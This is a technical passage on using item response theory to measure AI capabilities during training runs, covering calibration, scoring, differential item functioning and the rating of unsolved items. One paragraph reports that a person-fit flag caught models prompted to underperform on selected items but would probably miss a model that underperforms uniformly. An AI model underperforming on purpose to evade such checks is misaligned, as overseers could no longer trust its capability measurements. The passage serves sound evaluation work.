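Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above it succeeds 95% of the time.

The two-parameter formula adds discrimination, a, which controls how sharply the chance rises as ability passes the item's difficulty:

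P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With a = 2, a model one unit above the item succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item does much less to separate the two models. (An a close to zero can be a sign of a faulty answer key.)

The three-parameter formula adds a floor, c, for guessing:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

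On a four-option question with c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance.

These formulas depend only on the gap between θ and b. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the tester has to choose a zero point, usually the average ability of the calibration models. With that choice, an ability of +2 means that a model is 2 units above their average, which does not measure how dangerous it is.

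The right formula depends on the number of calibration models and the format of the answers. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted all three formulas to the answers of 172 models on 22 datasets. The formulas with more parameters predicted held-back answers no better than the simplest one, probably because there were too few models to estimate the extra parameters. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold among the items of each of eight safety benchmarks, and chose the two-parameter formula. But the one-parameter formula scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks under a criterion that penalises each additional parameter.

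Most of those safety benchmarks ask for free-form answers, so their results are a poor guide to whether WMDP needs a guessing floor. If a checkpoint knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing on items of difficulty 0, a formula without the guessing parameter c assigns it an ability of −1.1, as if it had some knowledge. The tester can fix c at 0.25 instead of estimating it, or set it higher for items that models can often solve from the options alone.

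### Scoring one checkpoint by hand

Suppose earlier work has fixed the difficulties of five items at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with a = 1 and no guessing. A checkpoint gets the three easiest right and the two hardest wrong. To score it, the tester calculates how probable these five answers would be at each possible ability. The table gives the probability of each answer at three abilities, and the last row gives their product, which is the likelihood.

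| Item difficulty | Answer | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | right | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| −1 | right | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0 | right | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood | | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The answers are about 14 times as probable at an ability of 0 as at −2, and about twice as probable at 0 as at +2. In a finer search, the probability peaks at an ability of about 0.6, where the expected number of right answers equals the three that the checkpoint got. The standard error is 1.1, so five items give only a very rough estimate of the checkpoint's ability. With ten items at each difficulty and the same proportion right, the standard error would fall to 0.35.

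Guessing weakens the evidence most at the low end. If c were 0.25 for all five items, the same answers would be only about three times as probable at 0 as at −2, because a weak checkpoint could have got three answers right by guessing.

Under the one-parameter formula, the ability estimate depends only on how many items the checkpoint gets right. Under the two-parameter formula, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's a, so two models with the same percentage score can get different ability estimates. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe two models that both scored 83.3% on a common-sense test. Their estimated abilities under the three-parameter formula were 1.2 and 0.6, because the first model did better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating.

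If the checkpoint gets all five items wrong, the likelihood keeps rising as θ falls, so there is no best estimate. Many programs avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible before any answers come in. A common choice is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With this prior, a checkpoint with no right answers in the five-item example would get an estimated ability of −1.4, and the estimate for the checkpoint with three right answers would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

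A prior centered on the calibration average is a poor assumption for early checkpoints, whose true abilities may be far lower. It pulls their estimates up and makes later growth look smaller than it was. The tester can use a wider prior for early checkpoints, and should report a score at the floor as an upper limit on ability.

### Calibration, step by step

The calibration models should cover the range of ability that the run will pass through, come from many families, and take the test with the same prompts and answer format as the checkpoints. For a test of pretraining checkpoints, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used 102 pretrained models from a public leaderboard. They left out post-trained models, because their subject was pretraining, and any relatives of the models they meant to test. They also left out merged, distilled and further-trained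 versions, since clusters of near-identical models could skew the fit.

A large sample of models can contain much less variety than its size suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 1,000 leaderboard entries contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Item difficulties estimated from two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts members of the same families in both halves, so this result doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new family.

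Li and colleagues used a science benchmark to test whether item difficulties carry over to models left out of calibration. They calibrated without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then scored those models with short adaptive tests. The average error in predicting a model's percentage score on the full benchmark was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when the test models came from a random split. In a second experiment, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. The difficulties carried over to newer models with some loss of accuracy, which is encouraging for a developer who must calibrate before a training run and score checkpoints during it.

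The number of models limits how precisely the tester can estimate each item's difficulty. The table gives approximate standard errors under the one-parameter formula, assuming for simplicity that all the calibration models have the same known ability.

| Calibration models | Item that half of them pass | Item that 95% or 5% of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 102 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
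| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Halving the error in a difficulty estimate takes four times as many models. The simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) followed this rule for samples of 100 or more. They also showed that the same precision takes fewer models if the tester records the probability each model gives to the right answer, instead of just marking its answer right or wrong. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface often don't reveal those probabilities. Sending secret hazardous items to such a model also exposes them, so a developer may prefer open-weight models it can run in-house.

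Before fitting, the tester looks for items whose answers don't track ability. Li and colleagues dropped items that barely correlated with the models' total scores, along with items that more than 95% of models got right. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds a check on how often a stronger model does worse than a weaker one on each item, with a limit of 30% of the pairs.

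The 95% rule makes sense for comparing finished models, but it can make a test useless for early checkpoints. An item that nearly every finished model passes may be one of the few that distinguish a checkpoint at 5% of the run from one at 10%. To test early checkpoints, the tester should keep such items and calibrate them on weaker models.

The fitting program has to estimate abilities and difficulties together, although each depends on the other. A standard method starts with rough difficulties and works out how plausible each ability level is for each model. It then adjusts the difficulties to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, averaging over those plausible abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

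Discrimination estimates are especially prone to error in small samples. If the stronger calibration models all happen to pass an item and the weaker ones all fail it, the best-fitting a is infinite. To see how much of the high estimates was luck, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. On AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Adding priors to the fit raised this to 68%.

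A simple check of the formula's fit compares the share of models that pass each item with the share the formula predicts. A stricter check hides some answers during fitting and tests how well the formula predicts them. Truong and colleagues hid 20% of the answers. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, their one-parameter model gave the right answer the higher probability 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of this predictive power came from knowing how hard the questions were rather than how able the models were. The formula can therefore fit well overall even if its ability estimates are poor, so the tester should also check that two halves of the item set rank the models alike.

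Once the fit is acceptable, the tester freezes a, b and c and scores each new checkpoint by the likelihood method above. Refitting the items after every checkpoint could shift the scale, so a change in θ might come from the refit rather than from the model. With frozen items, two checkpoints can take different subsets of the test and still receive comparable scores. The usual standard error for θ covers only the uncertainty from the checkpoint's own answers, so it is too small when the item difficulties are also uncertain. The tester can allow for this by repeating the calibration on random resamples of the models and measuring how much θ varies.

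### Items that every model passes or fails

All four models in the small table at the start pass item 1. Lowering the item's difficulty, b, always makes those four passes more probable, so b has no best estimate. The same problem occurs when every model fails an item, except that the estimate of b increases towards infinity.

Adding more models doesn't solve this if they all give the same answer. Suppose 29 models of ability 0 all pass an item. That outcome has a probability of 82% if the item's difficulty is −5 and 99% if it is −8, so the answers barely distinguish the two. They do show that the item is not hard, because the probability is below 5% for any difficulty above about −2.2. The answers therefore put an upper limit on the item's difficulty, much as a run of failed agent tasks puts an upper limit on the success rate.

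A prior hides the problem without solving it. With a bell curve centred on 0, the program would give every such item a difficulty of about −2.4, whether its true difficulty was −3 or −8. At the other end, Hofmann and colleagues warn that all the items no calibration model solves effectively share one maximum difficulty, so their scale can't rank a new model that is stronger than the whole sample. (Ways to rate such items without model answers come in the next section.)

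Calibrating only on finished models leaves the easy end of the scale poorly measured, because nearly all of them pass the easy items. If 30 finished models of ability 0 answer an item of difficulty −4, which suits an early checkpoint, each has a 98% chance of passing, and the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is about 1.4. For an item of difficulty 0, the same models give a standard error of 0.37. Matching that precision on the easy item would take about 14 times as many models. Without that precision, a developer could score an early checkpoint on hundreds of easy items and still not know where it lies on the scale.

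The remedy is to calibrate with weak models, such as small open models and public checkpoints from other training runs. Checkpoints from the developer's own earlier runs can also help, but they should be far apart in training, because neighbouring checkpoints give nearly the same answers. Weak models mostly guess on four-option items, so their answers contain little information about difficulty. Cloze scoring may help with this.

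### What the scale assumes

IRT in this form assumes that one ability explains a model's answers. If that assumption is wrong, a single scale can hide a change in one skill behind a change in another. Hofmann and colleagues saw this with Amber-6.7B, whose truthfulness fell during pretraining. When they fitted one scale to six benchmarks together, the model's estimated ability rose even when they tested it only on the truthfulness questions. Their fit had given most weight to the questions that followed the general upward trend. Fitting a separate scale to each benchmark worked better, which is a reason to use separate scales for biology and cyber tests.

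Pooling base checkpoints with post-trained models makes this assumption even less likely to hold, because format problems lower the base checkpoints' scores and refusals lower the post-trained models' scores. For example, 73% of the calibration models might be able to answer an item of difficulty −1. If half of those models are post-trained and 60% of the post-trained ones refuse, the pass rate drops to 51% and the fitted difficulty comes out near 0. A base checkpoint, which doesn't refuse, then gets too much credit for a right answer, so its estimated ability is too high. Post-training may then appear to reduce the model's knowledge when it has changed only the model's behaviour.

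The second assumption is that, among models of equal ability, a right answer to one item doesn't make a right answer to another more likely. Questions about the same laboratory protocol can violate this, as can the steps of one cyber attack, because an agent that fails at step four never attempts step five. Pooling can also violate it, because a base checkpoint that can't use lettered options fails many items together, and a post-trained model may refuse a whole topic. Such clusters make the test look more precise than it is. If 100 items form 20 groups of five, and a model always gets all five items in a group right or all five wrong, the test provides only 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the true standard error is 2.2 times the reported one.

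To detect clusters, the tester subtracts the predicted probability from each answer's score and correlates the residuals for each pair of items across the models. Li and colleagues found an adjusted correlation above 0.2 in only about 1% of item pairs on most of their five benchmarks, and in 2% on a truthfulness test. In a cyber range, the steps of an attack are certain to depend on each other, so it is safer to treat each attack as one item with partial credit.

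The third assumption is that an item works the same way for every group of models. A base checkpoint and a post-trained model with equal knowledge should have the same chance of answering it correctly. Testers call a violation of this assumption differential item functioning (DIF).

### Testing for items that behave differently

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used a method that a tester could adapt to base and post-trained models. The paper compared translations of the same test, which about 100 models took in each language. The adapted version has four steps.

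1. Fit the one-parameter formula separately to the base models and the post-trained models. Each fit sets its own zero point, so the two lists of difficulties are not yet comparable.
2. Choose anchor items that should behave alike in both groups, and use them to put the two lists on one scale. Suppose the anchors average 0.2 among base models and −0.6 among post-trained ones. Every other item should then also be 0.8 lower in the second list.
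3. For each remaining item, subtract the expected difficulty from the estimated one. If an item has a difficulty of 0.5 for base models, the expected value for post-trained models is −0.3. If the estimate is 1.4, the item is 1.7 units harder than it should be, perhaps because of refusals.
4. Divide that shift by its standard error, and correct for the number of items tested. With standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5 in the two groups, the shift is 2.7 times its own standard error. That would be significant for a single item. Among 1,000 items, though, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so Dhar and colleagues used a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items at 5%.

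Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least across languages, which risks choosing items that look stable by chance. For hazardous tests, harmless biology or programming questions make better anchors because post-trained models are unlikely to refuse them. The test can't reveal a problem that affects every item equally. If base checkpoints lose the same amount on all lettered questions, including the anchors, they simply look less able. Comparing lettered and cloze scores is the better check for that problem.

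Small samples can detect only large shifts in difficulty. With 30 models in each group, even an item that half the models pass would have to shift by about 1.4 units, enough to lower the chance of success from 50% to 20%, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is before any correction for testing multiple items. A tester with fewer models can instead compare the same model before and after post-training, which removes differences between families. A helpful-only version, if there is one, helps to separate refusals from other effects.

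Difficulty estimates were also more consistent across languages than discrimination estimates. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, translated school mathematics problems scored 0.54 for difficulty across 11 languages and only 0.19 for discrimination. Training stages may differ in ways that languages do not, but a developer who must carry parameters from one group to another has more reason to rely on difficulty (b) than on discrimination (a). The tester can drop the items that fail the test, or estimate a separate difficulty for them in each group and use the stable items to link the two scales.

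### IRT on safety benchmarks

In 2026 two teams applied IRT to safety tests on a larger scale, and one included WMDP-Bio. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to six benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models on each and 29 on WMDP-Bio. Collecting the answers for WMDP-Bio and one other multiple-choice test cost about $100 and took a day, so cost is not the main obstacle to calibrating a multiple-choice test.

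They counted a wrong answer on WMDP-Bio as safe, so a higher θ means less hazardous knowledge. Reversing the signs of θ and b converts their scale to the one used here without changing the fit. Their formula did not include a floor for guessing, although the questions have four options.

The team wanted to know how many items it takes to rank models in nearly the same order as the full test. They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and measured the rank correlation between the ten models' results on the short test and their percentage scores on the full one. For WMDP-Bio, that left 19 models for calibrating 1,273 items.

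| How the items were chosen and scored | 78 items | 234 items |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice, IRT ability | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| One fixed set chosen with IRT, IRT ability | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Random choice, percentage right | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Random choice, IRT ability | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The adaptive test used only 78 items, 6% of the full test. But a random 78 scored by plain percentage did almost as well, and on random items the IRT score did worse than the percentage. One likely reason is that 19 models are too few to estimate two parameters for each item. The comparison also favours the percentage score, because the target was itself a ranking by percentage. A developer comparing two checkpoints needs to know the size of the error in θ, which a correlation between rankings doesn't measure.

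Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models near the ceiling. On a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, yet their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this spread is only a change of scale. A model that scored 95.7% failed 43 prompts and one that scored 99.9% failed one, so the raw counts already showed a clear difference. IRT stretches the top of the scale but can't add information that the answers lack, so two models that pass every prompt remain tied.

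Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 chat models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. They found three separate abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A single ability explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. They built a fixed 25-item test for each ability and measured each test's typical error (root-mean-square error) on models left out of the calibration.

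| Ability | 25 items chosen with IRT | 25 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 |

The gain was clear for refusal strictness and negligible for contextual harm. Ten adaptively selected items gave 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones on three of the benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. IRT therefore saves most when each answer is expensive and the test has to be very short. Agent tasks fit those conditions better than multiple-choice questions do, but both teams used single prompts rather than agent tasks.

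The second team also tested whether a model's pattern of answers fits its estimated ability. In the five-item example, a checkpoint that passed the three hardest items and failed the two easiest would get the same θ of 0.6, although that pattern is about 400 times less probable than the original one. A flag for such patterns caught 80 to 100% of the models prompted to behave differently on selected items. Under two of the three prompts that told models to change their behaviour on every item, it caught only about 20%, because a model that changes uniformly looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. On a hazardous-capability test, the same flag could pick out a checkpoint that refuses one topic but would probably miss one that underperforms throughout.

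Seven of these eight benchmarks measure how models respond to harmful or harmless requests, and the other measures truthfulness. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well IRT would measure laboratory or hacking skill. Spagliardi and colleagues add that item parameters are specific to the sampled models, not fixed properties of the items. Both studies used released models for calibration, so a developer who wants a WMDP-Bio scale that covers early pretraining would first have to collect answers from much weaker models.

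## Rating the difficulty of items no model has solved

When every calibration model fails an item, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty. These items matter most late in a training run, when the checkpoints pass nearly everything else. Until a checkpoint solves one, the tester has to estimate its difficulty from how well people do on it or from its text.

### Expert solve rates

A tester can give the item to a panel of experts and count how many solve it. If the experts are about equally able and 20% succeed, the one-parameter formula places the item's difficulty 1.4 units above their ability. The tester can then convert that figure to the models' scale using items that experts and models both solve some of the time.

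Experts are expensive, so panels tend to be small. If two experts out of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 56%. That range covers nearly four units of difficulty, about the gap between an item that a checkpoint passes 88% of the time and one it passes 12% of the time. If all ten fail, the panel's results, like the models', give only a lower limit on the item's difficulty. Ten people guessing on a four-option item would get 2.5 right answers on average, so it is better to ask the panel for written answers than to have them choose from the options.

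Experts also fail for reasons that don't apply to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR paid contractors to attempt tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. This gave them a reason to guess quickly, or to give up and move on to a task that suited them better.

Solve rates also depend on the panel's tools. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, most participants in its study failed to solve the harder security puzzles in eight hours with the chatbots of August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. A reported solve rate should therefore include the date and a list of permitted tools.

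### Human completion time

Kwa and colleagues used the time a skilled person needs as the measure of difficulty. For each model they fitted a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β controls how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as the IRT formulas, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability.

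Suppose a checkpoint passes 77% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 23% of tasks that take 4 hours. The log-odds of passing are +1.2 and −1.2. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so β is 2.4 divided by 4, or 0.6 per doubling. The 50% point is two doublings above 15 minutes, so the time horizon is one hour. The fitted curve then predicts pass rates on longer tasks.

| Human time | Predicted success |
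|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

An 8-hour task that no model has solved would sit three doublings above this checkpoint's horizon, or 1.8 units above its ability.

On METR's tasks, human time is a good predictor overall. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variance in tasks' average success rates across models. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from model answers and got nearly the same figure, 81%. The two results share a set of tasks, so they are not independent. Even at 81%, the difficulties of tasks with equal human times have a standard deviation 44% as large as that of the whole set, so the rating of a single item can be well off. (Liu and colleagues predicted time from difficulty. A tester who needs difficulty from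 time should fit the line in that direction, because inverting theirs would spread the difficulties about 20% too widely.)

The relationship between human time and difficulty for models also does not hold at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 METR tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere, so it increases much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Reading time may be part of the reason. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings, they saw people spend 25 to 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit.

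For unsolved items, the more serious problem is extrapolation. The longest METR tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight beyond that. They also cite earlier work in which human time poorly predicted model success on video understanding and a broad range of workplace tasks. Biology items may have the same problem. A virologist might answer a troubleshooting question in two minutes because of ten years of lab work, and that time would not reflect how rare the knowledge is.

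Some tasks are slow for people and easy for models. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of puzzles about attacking AI systems, includes one that took people 41.6 hours on average (possibly including breaks) and models between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. Yet 82% of the people who tried it succeeded, so by solve rate it was an easy item. Models can also fail tasks that people finish quickly. One of METR's internal tasks, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer of the code under five minutes, but three models failed it in about 30 attempts.

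### Who the timings rest on

The timings come from few people per task. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four, and only successful attempts count towards the time. METR had no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The data are weakest for long tasks. For many of them, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, and leaving out the failures biases the recorded time downwards. Who is timed matters even more. On four issues from METR's own code, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. At 0.6 units per doubling, switching from one group to the other would move an item's difficulty rating by 1.4 to 2.5 units.

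Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the benchmark rests on an "exceedingly small, biased sample". This flaw matters less for a model's horizon than for the rating of one item. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a new task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the results generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals, though those were wide. Random timing errors partly cancel over 200 tasks, but a tester rating one unsolved item has no other tasks to average over.

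Human timing data is even more limited for cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main suite and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research involved ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

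### Time to first solution in security contests

Security contests record when each team submits an answer, so they provide human times without separate data collection. The usual measure is first-solve time, the time until the first team succeeds. This measure strongly predicted an agent's success in the original tests for *Cybench* (2024). Working without hints, the agent solved 73% of the tasks with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes and none of the longer ones.

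Later evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues used model answers to predict the first-solve times of Cybench tasks. The predictions explained 45% of the variance, though 92% of them fell within a factor of two. The study left out tasks that no model had solved because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. It therefore provides no evidence about the tasks for which a tester would most need first-solve times.

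A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it depends on how many teams enter. Suppose solve times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and one team in six needs less than half the median time. The fastest of 100 teams would then take about a sixth of the median time, and the fastest of 1,000 about a ninth, so the same puzzle would look easier at the larger contest. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, points out that teams may also split up the puzzles or work through them in order. Peters had based other time estimates on first-solve times, and accepted that this could help explain why the resulting cyber horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

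Using more of the contest data helps, but the tester still has to decide who counts as an expert. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measured each team's time from opening the challenge to submitting the answer. The estimated time horizon changed with the percentage of top teams that the researchers treated as experts.

A further problem with recent contests is that the fastest team may be using an AI agent. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes agents that would place in the upper half of a live leaderboard on medium-difficulty puzzles. These agents still fail on puzzles that need new mathematics in cryptography or depend on unusual program logic. A tester who wants human times should use contests from before such agents were common, or contests that enforce a ban on them.

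### Expert ratings

The cheapest way to use experts is to ask them how hard an item looks or how long it would take. Their estimates can differ noticeably. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack on its simulated corporate network would take 14 hours of expert work, while *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives about 20 hours for what appears to be the same network. On a logarithmic scale, though, the difference is small: half a doubling, or about 0.3 units in the example above.

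Errors that vary with difficulty are more misleading, because a developer could mistake them for faster learning. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, experts had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer already familiar with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates understated contractors' actual times most on the easiest issues. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period, and the researchers suspect that the estimates explain part of the gap.

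Experts may find it easier to compare items than to guess how many hours each would take. The tester can give them a dozen items of known difficulty and ask where each unsolved item belongs among them. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) plans to pay a security professional for time estimates and check them against first-solve times where those exist.

### Difficulty predicted from the text

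A computer can also predict difficulty from an item's wording. In amortised calibration, the tester trains a predictor once on items that models have already answered, then applies it to new items with almost no extra effort.

Truong and colleagues put a short description of the dataset in front of each question and used a language model, Llama-3-8B, to turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. Their predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to estimate the question's difficulty. The fitting loop matches ordinary calibration, except that it adjusts one set of weights shared by all questions instead of a separate difficulty for each question.

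The predicted difficulties accounted for the models' answers about as well as ordinary calibration did, on both training and test data. This result covers whole datasets and doesn't give the typical error for one item. The team also trained a generator to write questions of a requested difficulty. The study's average error of 0.15 is the gap between the requested difficulty and the one the predictor assigned. That comparison doesn't use any model's answers, so it doesn't give the typical error for one item either.

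The evidence is even weaker for unsolved items. Truong and colleagues removed questions on which all responses were identical, which would exclude any that every model failed. A predictor trained this way has to extrapolate to unsolved items. It would probably underestimate the difficulty of the hardest ones, because such predictors tend to pull unusual items towards the average. The wording of an agent task may also contain little of what makes it hard. For example, two cyber tasks can have the same instructions but use very different networks.

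Asking a language model directly has worked less well. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human completion times from the task descriptions. On Cybench, both models got the rough order right but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates bunched together and barely separated the longer tasks.

### Items that are hard for the wrong reason

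An item can stay unsolved because its answer key is wrong or its question has two defensible answers. Any method that infers difficulty from success would rate such an item among the hardest. An item may be faulty if experts confidently give different answers, or if strong models from several families all choose the same answer and the key marks it wrong.

METR had at least one person complete each task, which shows that a solution exists. For a biology item, a second expert can try to reach the reference answer without seeing it. Judging open-ended answers takes people who know the subject. When Kwa and colleagues had people score the same code changes, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91% and the contractors' at only 50 to 60%.

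A small token budget can also make an item look hard. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a difficulty rating applies only to the token budget used in testing.

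### From a provisional rating to a measured one

The tester can combine these sources before the run and replace them with model answers as those arrive.

1. Confirm that the item has a solution and that a second expert reaches the same answer. Set aside any item that fails this check, however hard it looks.
2. Collect two kinds of evidence that don't share the same weakness. For a cyber task, these might be timed attempts and a comparison with items of known difficulty. For a biology item, a solve rate from specialists is probably more useful than a time.
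3. Convert the evidence into a difficulty, using a line fitted to items that models have already solved, and attach a wide standard error. If the two kinds of evidence disagree by two units, the standard error should be at least one.
4. Run the item on checkpoints spread across the run, but leave it out of the ability estimate. Otherwise a wrong guess about the item would distort the ability used to correct that guess.
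5. After each result, update the difficulty. Suppose the provisional value is 3.0 with a standard error of 1, and a checkpoint of ability 1.5 attempts the item. A success lowers the estimate to about 2.3, and a failure raises it only to 3.2, because the formula already predicted failure. Before counting a failure, repeat the attempt with a larger token budget. Before counting a success, read the transcript for a shortcut or a published solution.
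6. Don't count repeated attempts as separate evidence. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures, where independent runs would have given about 60%. The same goes for the near-identical answers of neighbouring checkpoints.
7. Once models from several families have both passed and failed the item, calibrate it in the ordinary way and add it to the ability estimate. Then rescore the earlier checkpoints that attempted it, so that the whole curve uses the same set of difficulties.

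## Choosing how widely to spread item difficulty

A test with all its items at one difficulty measures ability precisely near that difficulty and poorly elsewhere. The checkpoints of a training run differ widely in ability, so a tester with a limited number of items has to choose how widely to spread their difficulty.

### Fisher information

Fisher information is the amount an item contributes to the precision of an ability estimate. Under the two-parameter formula it is

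I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that a model of ability θ answers correctly. The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is 50%, which is where ability equals difficulty. It falls to 0.09 when P is 90% and to 0.01 when P is 99%, because the tester learns little from a result that was nearly certain in advance. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its peak information but halves its reach. With a = 1.5, an item gives at least half its peak information within about 1.2 units of its difficulty. With a = 3, it does so only within 0.6 units.

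If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√I, where I is the total.

Hofmann and colleagues applied the formula to HellaSwag, the common-sense test, in a simulated training run of 50 checkpoints whose ability rose evenly from −7 to +7. The most informative questions shifted from very easy ones at the start of the run to very hard ones at the end.

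Guessing reduces the information an item provides. With a = 1.5, a four-option item provides 60% of the information it would without guessing when its difficulty equals the checkpoint's ability, but only 22% when it is 1.5 units too hard. Multiple-choice items for weak checkpoints should therefore be somewhat easier than the difficulty calculated from the formula without guessing.

### Sixty items, concentrated or spread

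Suppose a tester has 60 items with a = 1.5 and no guessing. The tester could place all 60 at difficulty 0. At an ability of 0, each item would have information of 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625, for a total of 33.75 and a standard error of 0.17. At an ability of 3, the chance of success on each item would be 98.9%, the total information only 1.5, and the standard error 0.83. Alternatively, the tester could place 12 items at each of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. The table compares the two options' standard errors, which are the same at a negative ability as at the matching positive one.

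| Ability | All 60 items at 0 | 12 items at each of five difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.61 |

Spreading item difficulty widely makes a test less precise in the middle of the ability range. At an ability of 0, the spread test would need 169 items to match the concentrated test. Near that point, a gain between two checkpoints has to be about 0.8 units to be statistically significant on the spread test, compared with 0.5 on the concentrated one. At an ability of 3 the advantage reverses, and the concentrated test would need about 385 items to match the spread one. Even its standard error of 0.83 there understates the problem, because a checkpoint of ability 3 has a 51% chance of passing all 60 items, and a perfect score gives the tester no upper limit on the checkpoint's ability.

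The concentrated test is therefore the better choice only if the model's ability stays within about 1.5 units of the test's difficulty for the whole run, which will be true of few runs worth monitoring.

The spread test is slightly less precise at its ends because a checkpoint there has items on only one side. Moving a few items outwards, so that the five difficulties have 15, 10, 10, 10 and 15 items, makes the standard error about 0.31 at all five. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* also recommends this U-shaped arrangement for even precision, but with items of low to moderate discrimination, and warns that overall precision will be low. Less discriminating items bring no benefit here, since with a = 0.75 the evenly spread test would have standard errors of 0.43 in the middle and 0.51 at the ends.

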